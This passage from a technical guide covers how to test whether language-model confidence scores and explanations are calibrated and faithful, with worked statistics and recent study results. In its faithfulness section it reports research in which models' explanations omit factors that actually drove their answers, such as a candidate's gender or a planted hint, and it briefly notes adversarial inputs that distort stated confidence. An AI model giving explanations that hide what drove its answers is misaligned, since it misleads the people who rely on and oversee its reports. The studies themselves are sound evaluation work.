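A slope of 1 doesn't by itself show that scores are calibrated. If *b* is 1 but *a* is −1, cases scored 0.9 come true 77% of the time and cases scored 0.5 only 27% of the time. *Use and misuse of the calibration slope* (Stevens and Poppe, 2020) reviewed 33 papers that tested medical prediction models and found that 17 used the slope as their only measure of calibration. Checking only the average can also be misleading. The heart attack model predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths, yet its slope was 0.72.

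Scores that are too high or too low overall can matter more than a small difference in ranking. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two heart disease risk models that were compared on two million British patients. Their AUROCs were almost the same, 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, the calibrated model would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men, and the other model would have selected 206.

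### Errors made at high confidence

Users are most likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a high score, so a test should count how many errors have high scores. Liu and colleagues report that 69% of the errors made by gpt-6-sol, the ordinary language model in their test, had a confidence of 0.9 or more. The share was 47% for gpt-6-luna, OpenAI's decision model, and 10% for Cloudflare's clef.

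This measure should be read alongside the share of all decisions made at high confidence. A model that gives every answer 0.95 and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it makes all its errors at high confidence. Gpt-6-sol gave 88% of its decisions a confidence of 0.9 or more, while clef gave only 25% of its decisions that level. These shares imply that, for both models, decisions at that level were wrong about a third as often as the rest. So clef's high scores are about as informative as gpt-6-sol's, and clef makes few errors at high confidence mainly because it seldom gives high scores.

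The error rate among high scores is more directly useful. Gpt-6-luna was right on only 77% of the decisions it scored 0.9 or higher, so anyone who accepted those decisions without checking would have been wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose 50 cases each have a score of 0.9, and the score is exactly right. The share that turn out correct will still vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 0.042. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 8 points, so a result of 41 correct out of 50 would be compatible with perfect or near-perfect calibration. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, and a margin of 2 points requires about 860.

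Testing for rare errors takes even more cases. A system that makes errors in 1% of cases has a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 cases without one. So about 300 error-free cases are needed to support a claim, with the usual 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If one error turns up, about 475 cases are needed. The claim usually concerns only the answers that a system will accept without review, and then all 300 cases have to come from that group. If one answer in ten scores high enough to be accepted, the developer has to run the system on about 3,000 cases to get 300 answers to mark. The same arithmetic applies to checking a grader. In Sánchez's audit, a human review of 25 answers that the program had accepted found no mistakes, but that result is still consistent with a rate of wrongly accepted answers of up to about 13%.

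For the whole test, *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 cases in which the event happened, and ideally 200 or more. Van Calster and colleagues cite a minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. These figures come from medical statistics and are rough guides. For a confidence score, the scarce cases are usually the wrong answers. If a model is right 95% of the time, a developer has to mark about 4,000 answers to find 200 wrong ones. With a smaller set, the developer can still estimate the slope and the overall shift.

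Repeated runs of the same question don't count as new cases. Sánchez ran each of the 41 questions three times, for 123 answers. If those answers were independent, an accuracy of 83% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. If an agent always got the same result on all three runs of a question, there would be only 41 independent cases, and the margin would be about 12 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between. To account for this when comparing results, Sánchez drew whole questions at random, with all their runs, and recomputed the result 20,000 times to see how much it varied.

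### Why ECE needs a baseline

Expected calibration error (ECE) is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, as *V-ECE* (2026) points out. It averages the size of the gaps without their direction, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. The effect can be large. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads its scores evenly between 0 and 1, its expected ECE is roughly:

| Cases | Groups | Expected ECE |
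|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.014 |

An ECE of 0.05 from 500 cases is therefore not evidence that such a model is miscalibrated. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), this bias becomes negligible only when there are few groups relative to the number of cases.

But with fewer groups, opposite errors cancel more easily, as with the scores of 95 and 100 in the earlier example. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that an ECE estimate must account for both problems. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that going from 5 to 50 equal intervals changed the ECE by up to 0.02 on synthetic data.

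A simulation provides the missing baseline. The developer keeps the scores but replaces the real outcomes with random ones, so that a case scored 0.7 comes true with probability 0.7, and then computes the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of ECEs a calibrated model would get with these scores and groups. If the real ECE is no higher than most of the simulated ones, the test has not detected miscalibration.

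Comparisons between models on the same cases can be more robust than the individual figures. Liu and colleagues got the same ranking of their six models with 10 or 15 intervals, with groups of equal size, and after correcting for the bias.

### Opposite errors in subgroups

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to 100 letters from each of two hospitals. It is correct on 90 letters from one hospital and 70 from the other. Over all 200 letters it is correct 80% of the time, so the ECE is zero, but the score is off by 10 percentage points at each hospital. A diagram of the combined data cannot show this, so the developer has to know which hospital each letter came from and draw a separate diagram for each hospital.

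*Zuse* (2026) describes a decision model for European languages whose calibration error was low over all the data together but averaged 0.100 when measured separately on 14 datasets.

Useful subgroups can be defined by a document's source, length and language, by a patient's age and ethnic group, and by the model's answer. If a model is overconfident when it says that a patient takes a blood thinner and underconfident when it says the patient doesn't, the errors can cancel out and make its average look perfect.

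Each subgroup needs enough cases of its own. At a score of 0.9, ten subgroups of 50 cases each have 95% margins of about 8 percentage points either way. Among twenty perfectly calibrated subgroups, about one will fall outside its 95% margin by chance. Choosing the subgroups before looking at the results makes it easier to tell these chance deviations from real miscalibration.

Van Calster and colleagues advise against trying to calibrate a model for every possible combination of patient characteristics, a goal they call utopian. A developer can still check the groups for which an error would do the most harm.

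### Testing ratings against trained raters

Researchers usually test a rating by checking whether the model applies the scale as trained people do, because a rating doesn't predict an event. At least two people practise with the written descriptions of the levels, then rate the same cases independently and without seeing the model's ratings. The model's agreement with them is judged against their agreement with each other. If two pharmacists often disagree about what counts as serious, close agreement between the model and one of them may only mean that the model shares that person's habits.

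Cohen's kappa, used earlier for judges of quotations, treats all disagreements alike. On a graded scale, it makes more sense to weight each disagreement by the square of its distance. If *D* is the average squared difference between two sets of ratings, and *D*₀ is the average squared difference that chance would produce with the same mix of ratings, then weighted kappa is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D}{D_0}.$$

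Suppose a pharmacist uses the four-level scale for differences between a discharge letter and a family doctor's list, and puts 25 of 100 cases at each level. Two models also use each level 25 times, and both match the pharmacist on 80 cases. Model A is one level off in the other 20. Model B is three levels off, rating ten differences in wording as threats of serious harm and ten threats of serious harm as differences in wording. Ordinary kappa is 0.73 for both models. In the weighted version, *D*₀ is 2.5 for both, while *D* is 0.2 for Model A and 1.8 for Model B, so weighted kappa is 0.92 for Model A and 0.28 for Model B.

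The full table of the pharmacist's ratings against the model's is also worth printing, because it shows whether the model is generally too harsh or too lenient and whether a high agreement percentage is misleading. For example, if 95 of 100 cases belong at level 1, a model that always answers 1 agrees with the pharmacist 95% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

Agreement with people's judgments is not calibration, because the people can be wrong. If pharmacists underrate a dangerous interaction between two drugs, a model that copies them will agree with them perfectly and be just as wrong. A developer who counts how often a chosen outcome, such as an emergency admission within 30 days, follows each level can apply the tests above to those frequencies, but the results hold only for that outcome and that group of patients.

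### How current models do

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol appears in two recent studies, on three quite different tasks:

| Task | Answers | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 102 | 97.9 | 97.1% |
| Telling real portraits from AI-generated ones | 198 | 92.9 | 92.8% |
| Answering questions from financial documents | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |

The chart and document results are from Sánchez's September 2026 audit. In the document test, the agent searched a folder that held only the relevant files, then gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. All 123 of GPT-5.6-sol's scores were 90 or higher. In a second version, irrelevant documents filled the folder. Answers with scores of 90 or higher had an average confidence of 98.4 but were right 81.4% of the time.

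The model stated a confidence of about 98 on both the charts and the documents, but it was less accurate on the documents. It was therefore nearly calibrated on the charts and overconfident by 16 points on the documents. This supports the warning in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) that a system that is always very confident can have a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

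The grading mistakes somewhat exaggerate the gap on the documents. The 46 changed verdicts were spread over twelve sets of about 123 answers, so they would narrow the gap by about 3 points if GPT-5.6-sol had a typical share of them. The mistakes affect another of Sánchez's figures more. With irrelevant documents in the folder, 72% of the six agents' wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about half.

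Anthropic's Fable 5 had the opposite pattern. On the documents, its confidence averaged about 92 and it was right 89% of the time. On the charts, its confidence averaged 89 and it was right 97% of the time. A buyer comparing the two models' calibration would have preferred GPT-5.6-sol on the charts and Fable 5 on the documents.

*Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested 19 models. Each model saw four labelled examples, then judged 198 portraits one at a time and gave its confidence in each verdict. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 0.1 points above its accuracy, and its Brier score was 0.073. Most of the models from a month earlier were overconfident, one by 29 points.

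The gap of 0.1 is slightly too favorable to the model, because the accuracy figure gives real photographs half the weight, though they made up only a third of the images. If each image counts equally, the model was right 90.9% of the time and the gap is about 2 points. A model that gave every image a confidence of 0.909 would have had a Brier score of 0.083, so the individual scores added only a little information. Overconfidence on some images can also cancel out underconfidence on others in the average. GPT-5.6-sol recognized 98.5% of the real photographs but only 80.3% of the portraits made by ChatGPT. Unless its confidence was lower on the portraits by a similar amount, it was underconfident about the photographs and overconfident about the portraits.

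On the open conjectures, the success rate was 0.103 (95% interval 0.055 to 0.185), far below the average stated chance of 0.617. But that experiment used a more powerful model, and its scores were forecasts of whether it would solve a problem, made before it tried, rather than judgments of answers it had already written. It was also predicting success on problems nobody had solved, with no record of similar attempts to go by.

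ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, covers more models, but from earlier generations. Each model answered every question three times. ECE ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard reasoning setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper calls the best calibrated based on its Brier score, had an ECE of 0.069, and its difference from GPT-5 is far smaller than the variation between runs. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had an ECE of 0.053, but one person can't represent people in general. Calibration again depended on the subject. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the mathematics questions, while Flash-Lite was most overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. The overall figures therefore depend on the mix of questions, which was 50 of each type.

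### Carrying a result from one task to another

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues measured how much calibration depends on the task by testing five decision models on 9,852 items from six datasets, covering five types of error. The calibration slope was below 1 in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and error type. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy), and the model explained 15%.

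The remaining 27% is specific to particular pairings of model and task. When checking answers against a source document, gpt-6-luna's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 31 points, compared with an average of 7 for the five decision models. Its accuracy on that task stayed below 50% at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95. A developer would not have expected this from its results on other tasks or from other models' results on this one.

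The percentages would change with other models and other data. The five models are similar products, and a more varied group would probably have raised the model's share. The datasets also differ in how their makers defined and labelled errors, so some of the 58% may come from differences in grading. Still, the direction is consistent with the results for GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5.

Correcting scores for the task but not the model doesn't help much. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted a simple correction to the stated scores of small models. The average ECE was 0.157 with a single correction for all models and tasks, and 0.155 with a separate one for each task. It fell to 0.072 only with a separate correction for each model on each task. The same paper chose score thresholds on a set of science questions to keep errors under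 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. Every model exceeded the limit there, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points.

A correction fitted to one task can fail even on a task that looks similar. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a correction fitted to a set of school mathematics problems also improved calibration on a harder set, but a correction fitted to the harder set usually made calibration worse on the easier one.

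Changing the language seems to harm calibration less. The largest Zuse model's gap between confidence and accuracy on the same items varied between languages by little more than chance would produce. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) translated tasks into a language with little training data and found only minor changes in GPT-5.4's calibration, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 got somewhat worse at judging its factual recall.

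A calibration result is therefore evidence about one model, used with one prompt, on one kind of case. A hospital that has tested a model on discharge letters should not assume that its scores are also calibrated for radiology reports, and a vendor's figure from a public benchmark is even weaker evidence. The first check on a new task can be small. With 100 marked cases, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is enough to reveal a gap like GPT-5.6-sol's on the financial documents, but not one of 5 points. If a model gives nearly every case the same score, its calibration error is roughly the difference between that score and its accuracy, so the check mainly needs to measure accuracy on the new task.

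## Testing scores and explanations by changing the input

Outcomes sometimes come too late to test a score, or are never known. Nobody can check a forecast about 2028 until then, and experts may never settle whether a disputed news claim is true.

Even a score that matches outcomes well may depend on the wrong things. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* by simulating 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A scorer that used only the question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it gave right and wrong answers to the same question identical scores.

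A developer can detect such a scorer without knowing any outcomes by changing one thing in the input and comparing the scores. The developer should write down the expected effect on the score first, because almost any change can seem reasonable afterwards.

| Change to the input | Expected response |
|---|---|
| None (send the same request again) | The score stays the same, within a small margin |
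| Reword the request | The score stays the same |
| Ask about the opposite event | The two scores sum to 1 |
| Ask about a broader event that includes the first | The score stays the same or rises |
| Add a known risk factor | The risk stays the same or rises |
| Insert text that contains no evidence | The score stays the same |
| Remove the evidence that the explanation cites | The score moves |
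| Change a factor that the explanation doesn't mention | The score stays the same |

### Repeating and rewording the request

Sending the same request several times shows how much the score varies by chance, which sets the margin for all the other tests. Suppose repeated scores for one patient have a standard deviation of 0.04. Two single scores can differ by up to about 0.11 by chance, so a shift of 0.08 after an edit could be due to chance. Averaging ten runs for each version reduces the margin to about 0.035.

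The choice of measure affects how stable a model appears. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models rated short clinical summaries five times against written criteria. The intraclass correlation was at least 0.88 for every model, so most of the variation was between cases rather than between runs. But Fleiss's kappa, which counts only exact matches, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. Kappa is the more relevant figure if a product acts on the exact rating.

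Xia and colleagues tested rewording with ten scoring methods and 11 models. They phrased the instructions in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the scores of answers that meant the same. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of those scores. They also measured sensitivity, which compares the gap in score between answers with different meanings to the gap between answers with the same meaning. A sensitivity of 0 means that the score ignores what the answer says. These are the averages over all the models for a set of science questions:

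| Scoring method | Robustness to rewording | Sensitivity to the answer's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stated score | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Token score | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| P(IK) | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The stated scores hardly moved when the instructions changed, but they also hardly moved when the answer's meaning changed. A model that always writes 95 would be perfectly robust to rewording, so a rewording test needs a matching test in which the score should change. P(IK) is not sensitive to changes in the answer because it depends only on the question. *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (Xia, 2026) suggests that stated scores may be insensitive because models learn phrases that express certainty from the training data without learning when the evidence justifies them.

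Rewording the question is a harder test. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) reworded questions from prediction markets and gave both versions to OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model of the time. In 56% of pairs, the model's two probabilities were at least as far apart as 0.5 and 0.6, or differed by an equally serious amount elsewhere on the scale.

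### An event and its opposite

Suppose a model reads a patient's record and gives a probability of 0.7 that the patient will return to hospital within 30 days. In a separate request, it gives a probability of 0.5 that the patient will not return within 30 days. The two probabilities should sum to 1, because exactly one of these outcomes will happen, but they sum to 1.2. At least one of them is therefore wrong, though the test can't show which.

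A bettor could profit from the mistake if each score were the price of a ticket that pays 1 when its event happens. The bettor would sell the model both tickets for 1.20, pay out 1 on whichever event occurred, and keep 0.20. A set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side is called a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using Dutch books to test language models. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

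The theorem covers any finite set of related events. Let $p_i$ be the score for event *i* and $b_i$ the bettor's stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. In each possible outcome *j*, let $e_{ij}$ be 1 if event *i* happens and 0 if it doesn't. The largest profit that the bettor can guarantee is

$$L = \max_{b}\;\min_{j}\;\sum_i b_i\,(e_{ij} - p_i), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

A standard program can solve this quickly. *L* is zero if the scores are coherent. For scores of 0.7 and 0.5, the best stakes are −0.5 on each event, and *L* is 0.1.

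Paleka and colleagues use a related measure that penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. For an event with score *p* and its opposite with score *q*, it is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

They count a pair as a failure if *V* is 0.01 or more, which is about the value for 0.5 and 0.6. The readmission scores fail, with a *V* of 0.043. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 misses a sum of 1 by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but its *V* is 0.057 because an error of that size matters more when one event is supposed to be nearly impossible. The threshold allows for noise, since a model that gives 0.48 in one run and 0.50 in the next is still usable.

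Recent models still fail this test. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it 1,587 yes-or-no questions about future events. Another model wrote the opposite of each question, and GPT-5.1 forecast every question separately. The average squared gap between the sum of the two forecasts and 1 was 0.047, or a typical gap of about 0.22, close to the 0.2 in the readmission example. For questions with several alternatives, exactly one of which had to happen, the typical gap was about 0.47.

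By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on similar checks. In that study, the models gave probabilities for different outcomes of one event, such as which team will win a title, so they could presumably compare the outcomes as they answered. When testing, a developer should send related questions in separate requests if users will send them that way.

### Broader and narrower events

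If one event includes another, the broader event must be at least as probable as the narrower one. A candidate who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%, so scores of 0.50 for the first and 0.40 for the second can't both be right. The risk of readmission within 90 days also can't be below the risk within 30. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 forecast chains of such events, each broader than the one before. The model's probabilities wrongly fell by 0.019 per step on average, counting correct steps as zero. This error is much smaller than the error for opposites, but the rule is also easier to satisfy because it sets only a lower limit.

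A model's confidence scores for mutually exclusive answers to a question should sum to no more than 1, which is the rule behind the DINCO method described earlier. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* found that the totals tended to be higher on questions the model had answered wrongly, so a total above 1 can be a sign that the model doesn't know the answer, even without an answer key.

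### Why coherent scores can still be wrong

Forcing scores to obey the rules doesn't necessarily make them accurate. Replacing the readmission scores with the nearest coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4, reduces the total squared error over the two questions by 0.02 whether or not the patient returns. But if the patient does return, the error for the first question rises from 0.09 to 0.16.

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of making GPT-5.1's forecasts more coherent. They measured the Brier score on the original questions only:

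| Method | Change in Brier score | Reduction in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent scores | −2.8% | 100% |
| Have a language model reconcile the scores, without training | +4.0% | 100% |
| Train a model to reconcile them, using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | 82% to 90% |

The second method removed every violation but made the forecasts worse. The third left some violations but improved accuracy most. Without the forecaster's reasoning, its gain shrank to 2.7%. The reasoning contains information that the scores alone lack about which of two conflicting scores deserves more trust.

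Coherence is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a set of scores to be right. A model that answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question passes both the rewording test and the opposites test. Andrews likewise points out that beliefs in general can follow every rule of coherence and still be terrible.

Coherence has some value as an early sign of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters based on eight models and found that those with fewer violations overall tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.85. This is partly because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. The opposites test alone was unreliable, since its correlation with accuracy was at least 0.60 on prediction-market questions but negative on questions drawn from news articles.

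### Adding a risk factor

Medical knowledge provides further tests for an outcome risk score. If a patient's heart rate changes from normal to dangerously fast and everything else stays the same, the estimated risk of death shouldn't fall. A HEART total always passes tests like this because a worse finding never subtracts points, but a score that a language model produces directly may fail them.

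In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on notes about 1,001 intensive-care patients. They changed one value at a time, such as blood pressure or temperature, and checked whether the estimated risk of death rose when the new value was further from normal and fell when it was closer. The risk moved in the right direction in 67% of edits to the original notes and 88% of edits to short versions that listed only the vital signs, age, gender and ethnicity. Random movements would be right about half the time.

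The long notes contain much more information, which may draw the models' attention away from the edited value. Averages over all the patients hide the problem. In the original notes, the average risk rose with severity in 91% of the comparisons, even though a third of the individual edits moved the risk the wrong way. A developer should therefore count individual failures as well as plot an average curve.

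A correct direction also doesn't imply a correct level. Phi4-14B had the best result for direction on the original notes (73%) but the lowest accuracy (28%). Only 7% of the patients died, so the model must have predicted death for most of those who survived.

Some apparent failures may be faults in the test. Under the severity scale that Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues used, systolic blood pressure becomes "high" at 120, so a change from 118 to 122 counts as a deterioration, though a doctor might reasonably ignore it. Clinicians should approve the expected direction for each edit, and the edits should be large enough to matter.

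### Irrelevant and persuasive text

A score should not change when someone adds text that contains no evidence about the event. To test this with the letter about the blood thinner, a developer could add a paragraph on how apixaban works, or a sentence saying that the patient's wife takes the drug. The study of cancer patients described earlier included an accidental test of this kind, where the number of deaths among randomly chosen patients changed the risk score of someone unrelated to them.

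*CaliDist* (2026) turns this test into a scoring method. It adds several pieces of text that are related to the task but irrelevant or contradictory, and uses the resulting shifts in the answer and its confidence to adjust the original score. However, contradictory text can be evidence. If an inserted sentence says that the hospital stopped the drug, a model that lowers its confidence has responded correctly.

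Persuasive messages can also change a model's answers without adding new evidence. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) measured how often models kept their answers under several kinds of persuasion, then repeated the test while asking for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, the models resisted persuasion less when asked for a score. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, but Mistral 7B's rose sharply on one set of yes-or-no questions. Because asking for a score can change the behavior the score is supposed to describe, the robustness test should include the request.

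Some people will try to manipulate scores. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that altered inputs could seriously distort stated confidence, and that most defences were ineffective or made matters worse. A system that reads emails, web pages or other text from strangers should not rely on a stated score as its only protection.

### Whether the explanation names what moved the score

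A developer can test a score's explanation by changing the input. If the explanation is accurate, the score should change when the developer removes the evidence it cites, and stay the same when they change something it doesn't mention.

To test the explanation about the blood thinner, the developer deletes "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" from the letter and sends the request again. The developer has to compare the probability of the same event in both responses, in this case that the patient takes the drug. If the answer changes from yes to no, both with a confidence of 92, that probability falls from 0.92 to 0.08. If it stays high, the developer should check whether the letter mentions the drug elsewhere, because another mention would justify the high score. Deleting every mention gives a clearer test.

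In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of a hidden factor. They described two candidates for a nursing job to GPT-3.5, a man of 54 and a woman of 26, and asked which was better qualified. The model chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character traits, but never gender.

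They turn this comparison into a measure of faithfulness. The effect of a factor is the average change in the model's answers when someone changes that factor. If *P* is the distribution of answers after the change and *Q* the distribution before it, the size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is zero if nothing changes. For the gender swap, *P* is 0.70 and 0.30, *Q* is 0.26 and 0.74, and the divergence is 0.42. Matton and colleagues then count how often the explanations name each factor as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the factors' effects and how often the explanations name them.

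With a risk score, a developer can use the average change in the score as the effect. Here is an invented example for a patient in intensive care:

| Factor changed | Average change in risk | Explanations that name it |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 0.20 | 90% |
| Insurance type | 0.16 | 0% |
| Age | 0.10 | 50% |
| Kidney function | 0.02 | 80% |

The correlation is −0.19, so the explanations are a poor guide to which inputs affect the score. They leave out insurance type, which has a large effect, and usually cite kidney function, which has almost none. If changing the insurance type had no effect, the correlation would be about 0.6.

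The table is more useful than the correlation because it shows the developer which factor is missing. The correlation also doesn't reflect the overall size of the effects. If every change in risk were a hundredth as large, the correlation would still be −0.19, even though none of the factors would matter much. It is also unreliable when each case has only a few factors, so Matton and colleagues pool information across similar questions.

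The method was applied to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias, and others hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations included misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer.

### Hints that models don't mention

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might make their explanations more faithful. Researchers test this by adding a hint that points to a particular answer. Among the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, they count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier acknowledgment rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

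Young extended the test to 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or information in the question's metadata. Faithfulness varied with the model's design, its training and the kind of hint. Developers therefore can't assume that a faithfulness rate measured with one kind of hint applies to a model's explanations in general.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual interpretation of these results, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also notes that searching the text for the hint can give false positives, because a model may mention the hint in a final check even though it had no influence on the answer. The first objection has some merit, since an explanation can leave out a cause without containing anything false. But a doctor needs to know if a colleague's guess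 raised a patient's risk score, and an explanation that lists only the laboratory results omits this.

The same design works for scores. A developer can add a sentence such as "The referring doctor thinks this patient is high risk", measure how much the score rises, and check whether the explanation mentions the opinion. The rise may be justified here, because a doctor's opinion can be evidence, but the explanation should still mention it.

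### When an edited input is unnatural

A common objection to these tests is that edited inputs may not resemble any the system will receive in use. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues changed the two blood pressure values separately, so an edited patient could have a systolic pressure below the diastolic, which is impossible. They also drew "very low" heart rates from a range that starts at one beat per minute. Odd scores for impossible patients are weak evidence about how a model scores real ones. A changed number can also contradict a sentence elsewhere in the note. The models assigned lower probabilities to the edited notes, and larger edits lowered them further.

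The objection matters less for questions about opposite or broader events, which can be as natural as the originals, but someone still has to check them. Paleka and colleagues filtered out combinations such as the value of SpaceX given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 50 sets of generated questions for each of their three rules and found no mistakes, though the error rate for each rule could still be as high as about 6%.

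One way to test models on patient records is to make only small, plausible edits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) required the model to propose the smallest realistic change to a case that would lead to a different answer, then answer the edited case. The test rejected proposals that were too dramatic or circular, or that didn't produce the intended answer.

*LIBERTy* (2026) instead generates texts from a causal model, a diagram of which facts influence which others. If the developer changes a patient from stable to bleeding, the heart rate and blood pressure in the new text can change too. This makes the text more realistic, but the test then measures the combined effect of bleeding and its consequences rather than the effect of the word "bleeding" alone.

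A control edit helps with either approach. The developer makes a second change of similar size that shouldn't affect the score, such as replacing the patient's room number. If the score moves as much as it did after the medical edit, the model may be reacting to any change in the text.

### Whether risk words match the number

Many products have a language model describe a score that another system has computed, and the description can be wrong even when the score is right. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this step in nine models. Each prompt contained 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, presented as a prediction model's output. The language model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. Across prompts, the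 probabilities clustered around ten values from 0.05 to 0.95, with ten degrees of spread, and the topics ranged from cancer to restaurants.

The paper's "calibration" measures order, not a match with frequencies. It takes pairs of cases that got different phrases and computes the share in which the stronger phrase went with the higher number, counting ties as half. It then multiplies the result by a penalty for unused phrases, log *k* / log 7, where *k* is the number of phrases used. A model that ordered every case correctly with only four phrases would score 0.71. These are the results for five of the models:

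| Model | Order of likelihood phrases | Order of certainty phrases | Same likelihood phrase on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The small DeepSeek model nearly always gave the same phrase for the same input, but its phrases had little relation to the numbers. A developer who ran only the repeat test would have concluded that the model was reliable.

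A model could order risks correctly but still describe them poorly, for example by calling a 5% risk "likely" and a 15% risk "very likely". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared the phrases with published probability ranges. GPT-5.4 was off by 0.08 on average, while most other models were off by 0.24 to 0.41. No model did better when the prompt stated the central value and concentration of the probabilities, which suggests that the difficulty is in choosing the words rather than summarizing the numbers.

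The poor results for certainty are less convincing. Even the most spread-out predictions had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so a sensible speaker would never have called any of them "completely uncertain", but the penalty lowers the score of any model that doesn't use that phrase. The main analysis also ranked predictions by a concentration parameter instead of their actual spread. Ranking by spread raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57.

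A developer can avoid most of this problem by having code choose the phrase from a fixed table, so that each score always gets the same phrase. The language model can still contradict that phrase in the surrounding text. To check for this, the developer can keep the case the same, supply scores of 5, 15 and so on up to 95, and see whether the descriptions grow stronger as the scores rise.

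## Correcting scores after the fact and by training

A model that fails a calibration test may still give useful scores. If the answers it scores 95 are right 80% of the time, a developer can have code replace every 95 with an 80. Recalibration generalizes this by fitting a function to labelled cases and applying it to every new score. It doesn't change the model or its answers. Training the model to give better scores takes more computation and can change its answers, but unlike recalibration, it can also improve how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

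### Four ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds of a score, logit(*s*) = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number *T*, and Platt scaling multiplies them by *a* and adds *b*. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the result back into a probability:

$$\hat{s}_{\text{temp}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad \hat{s}_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\bigr).$$

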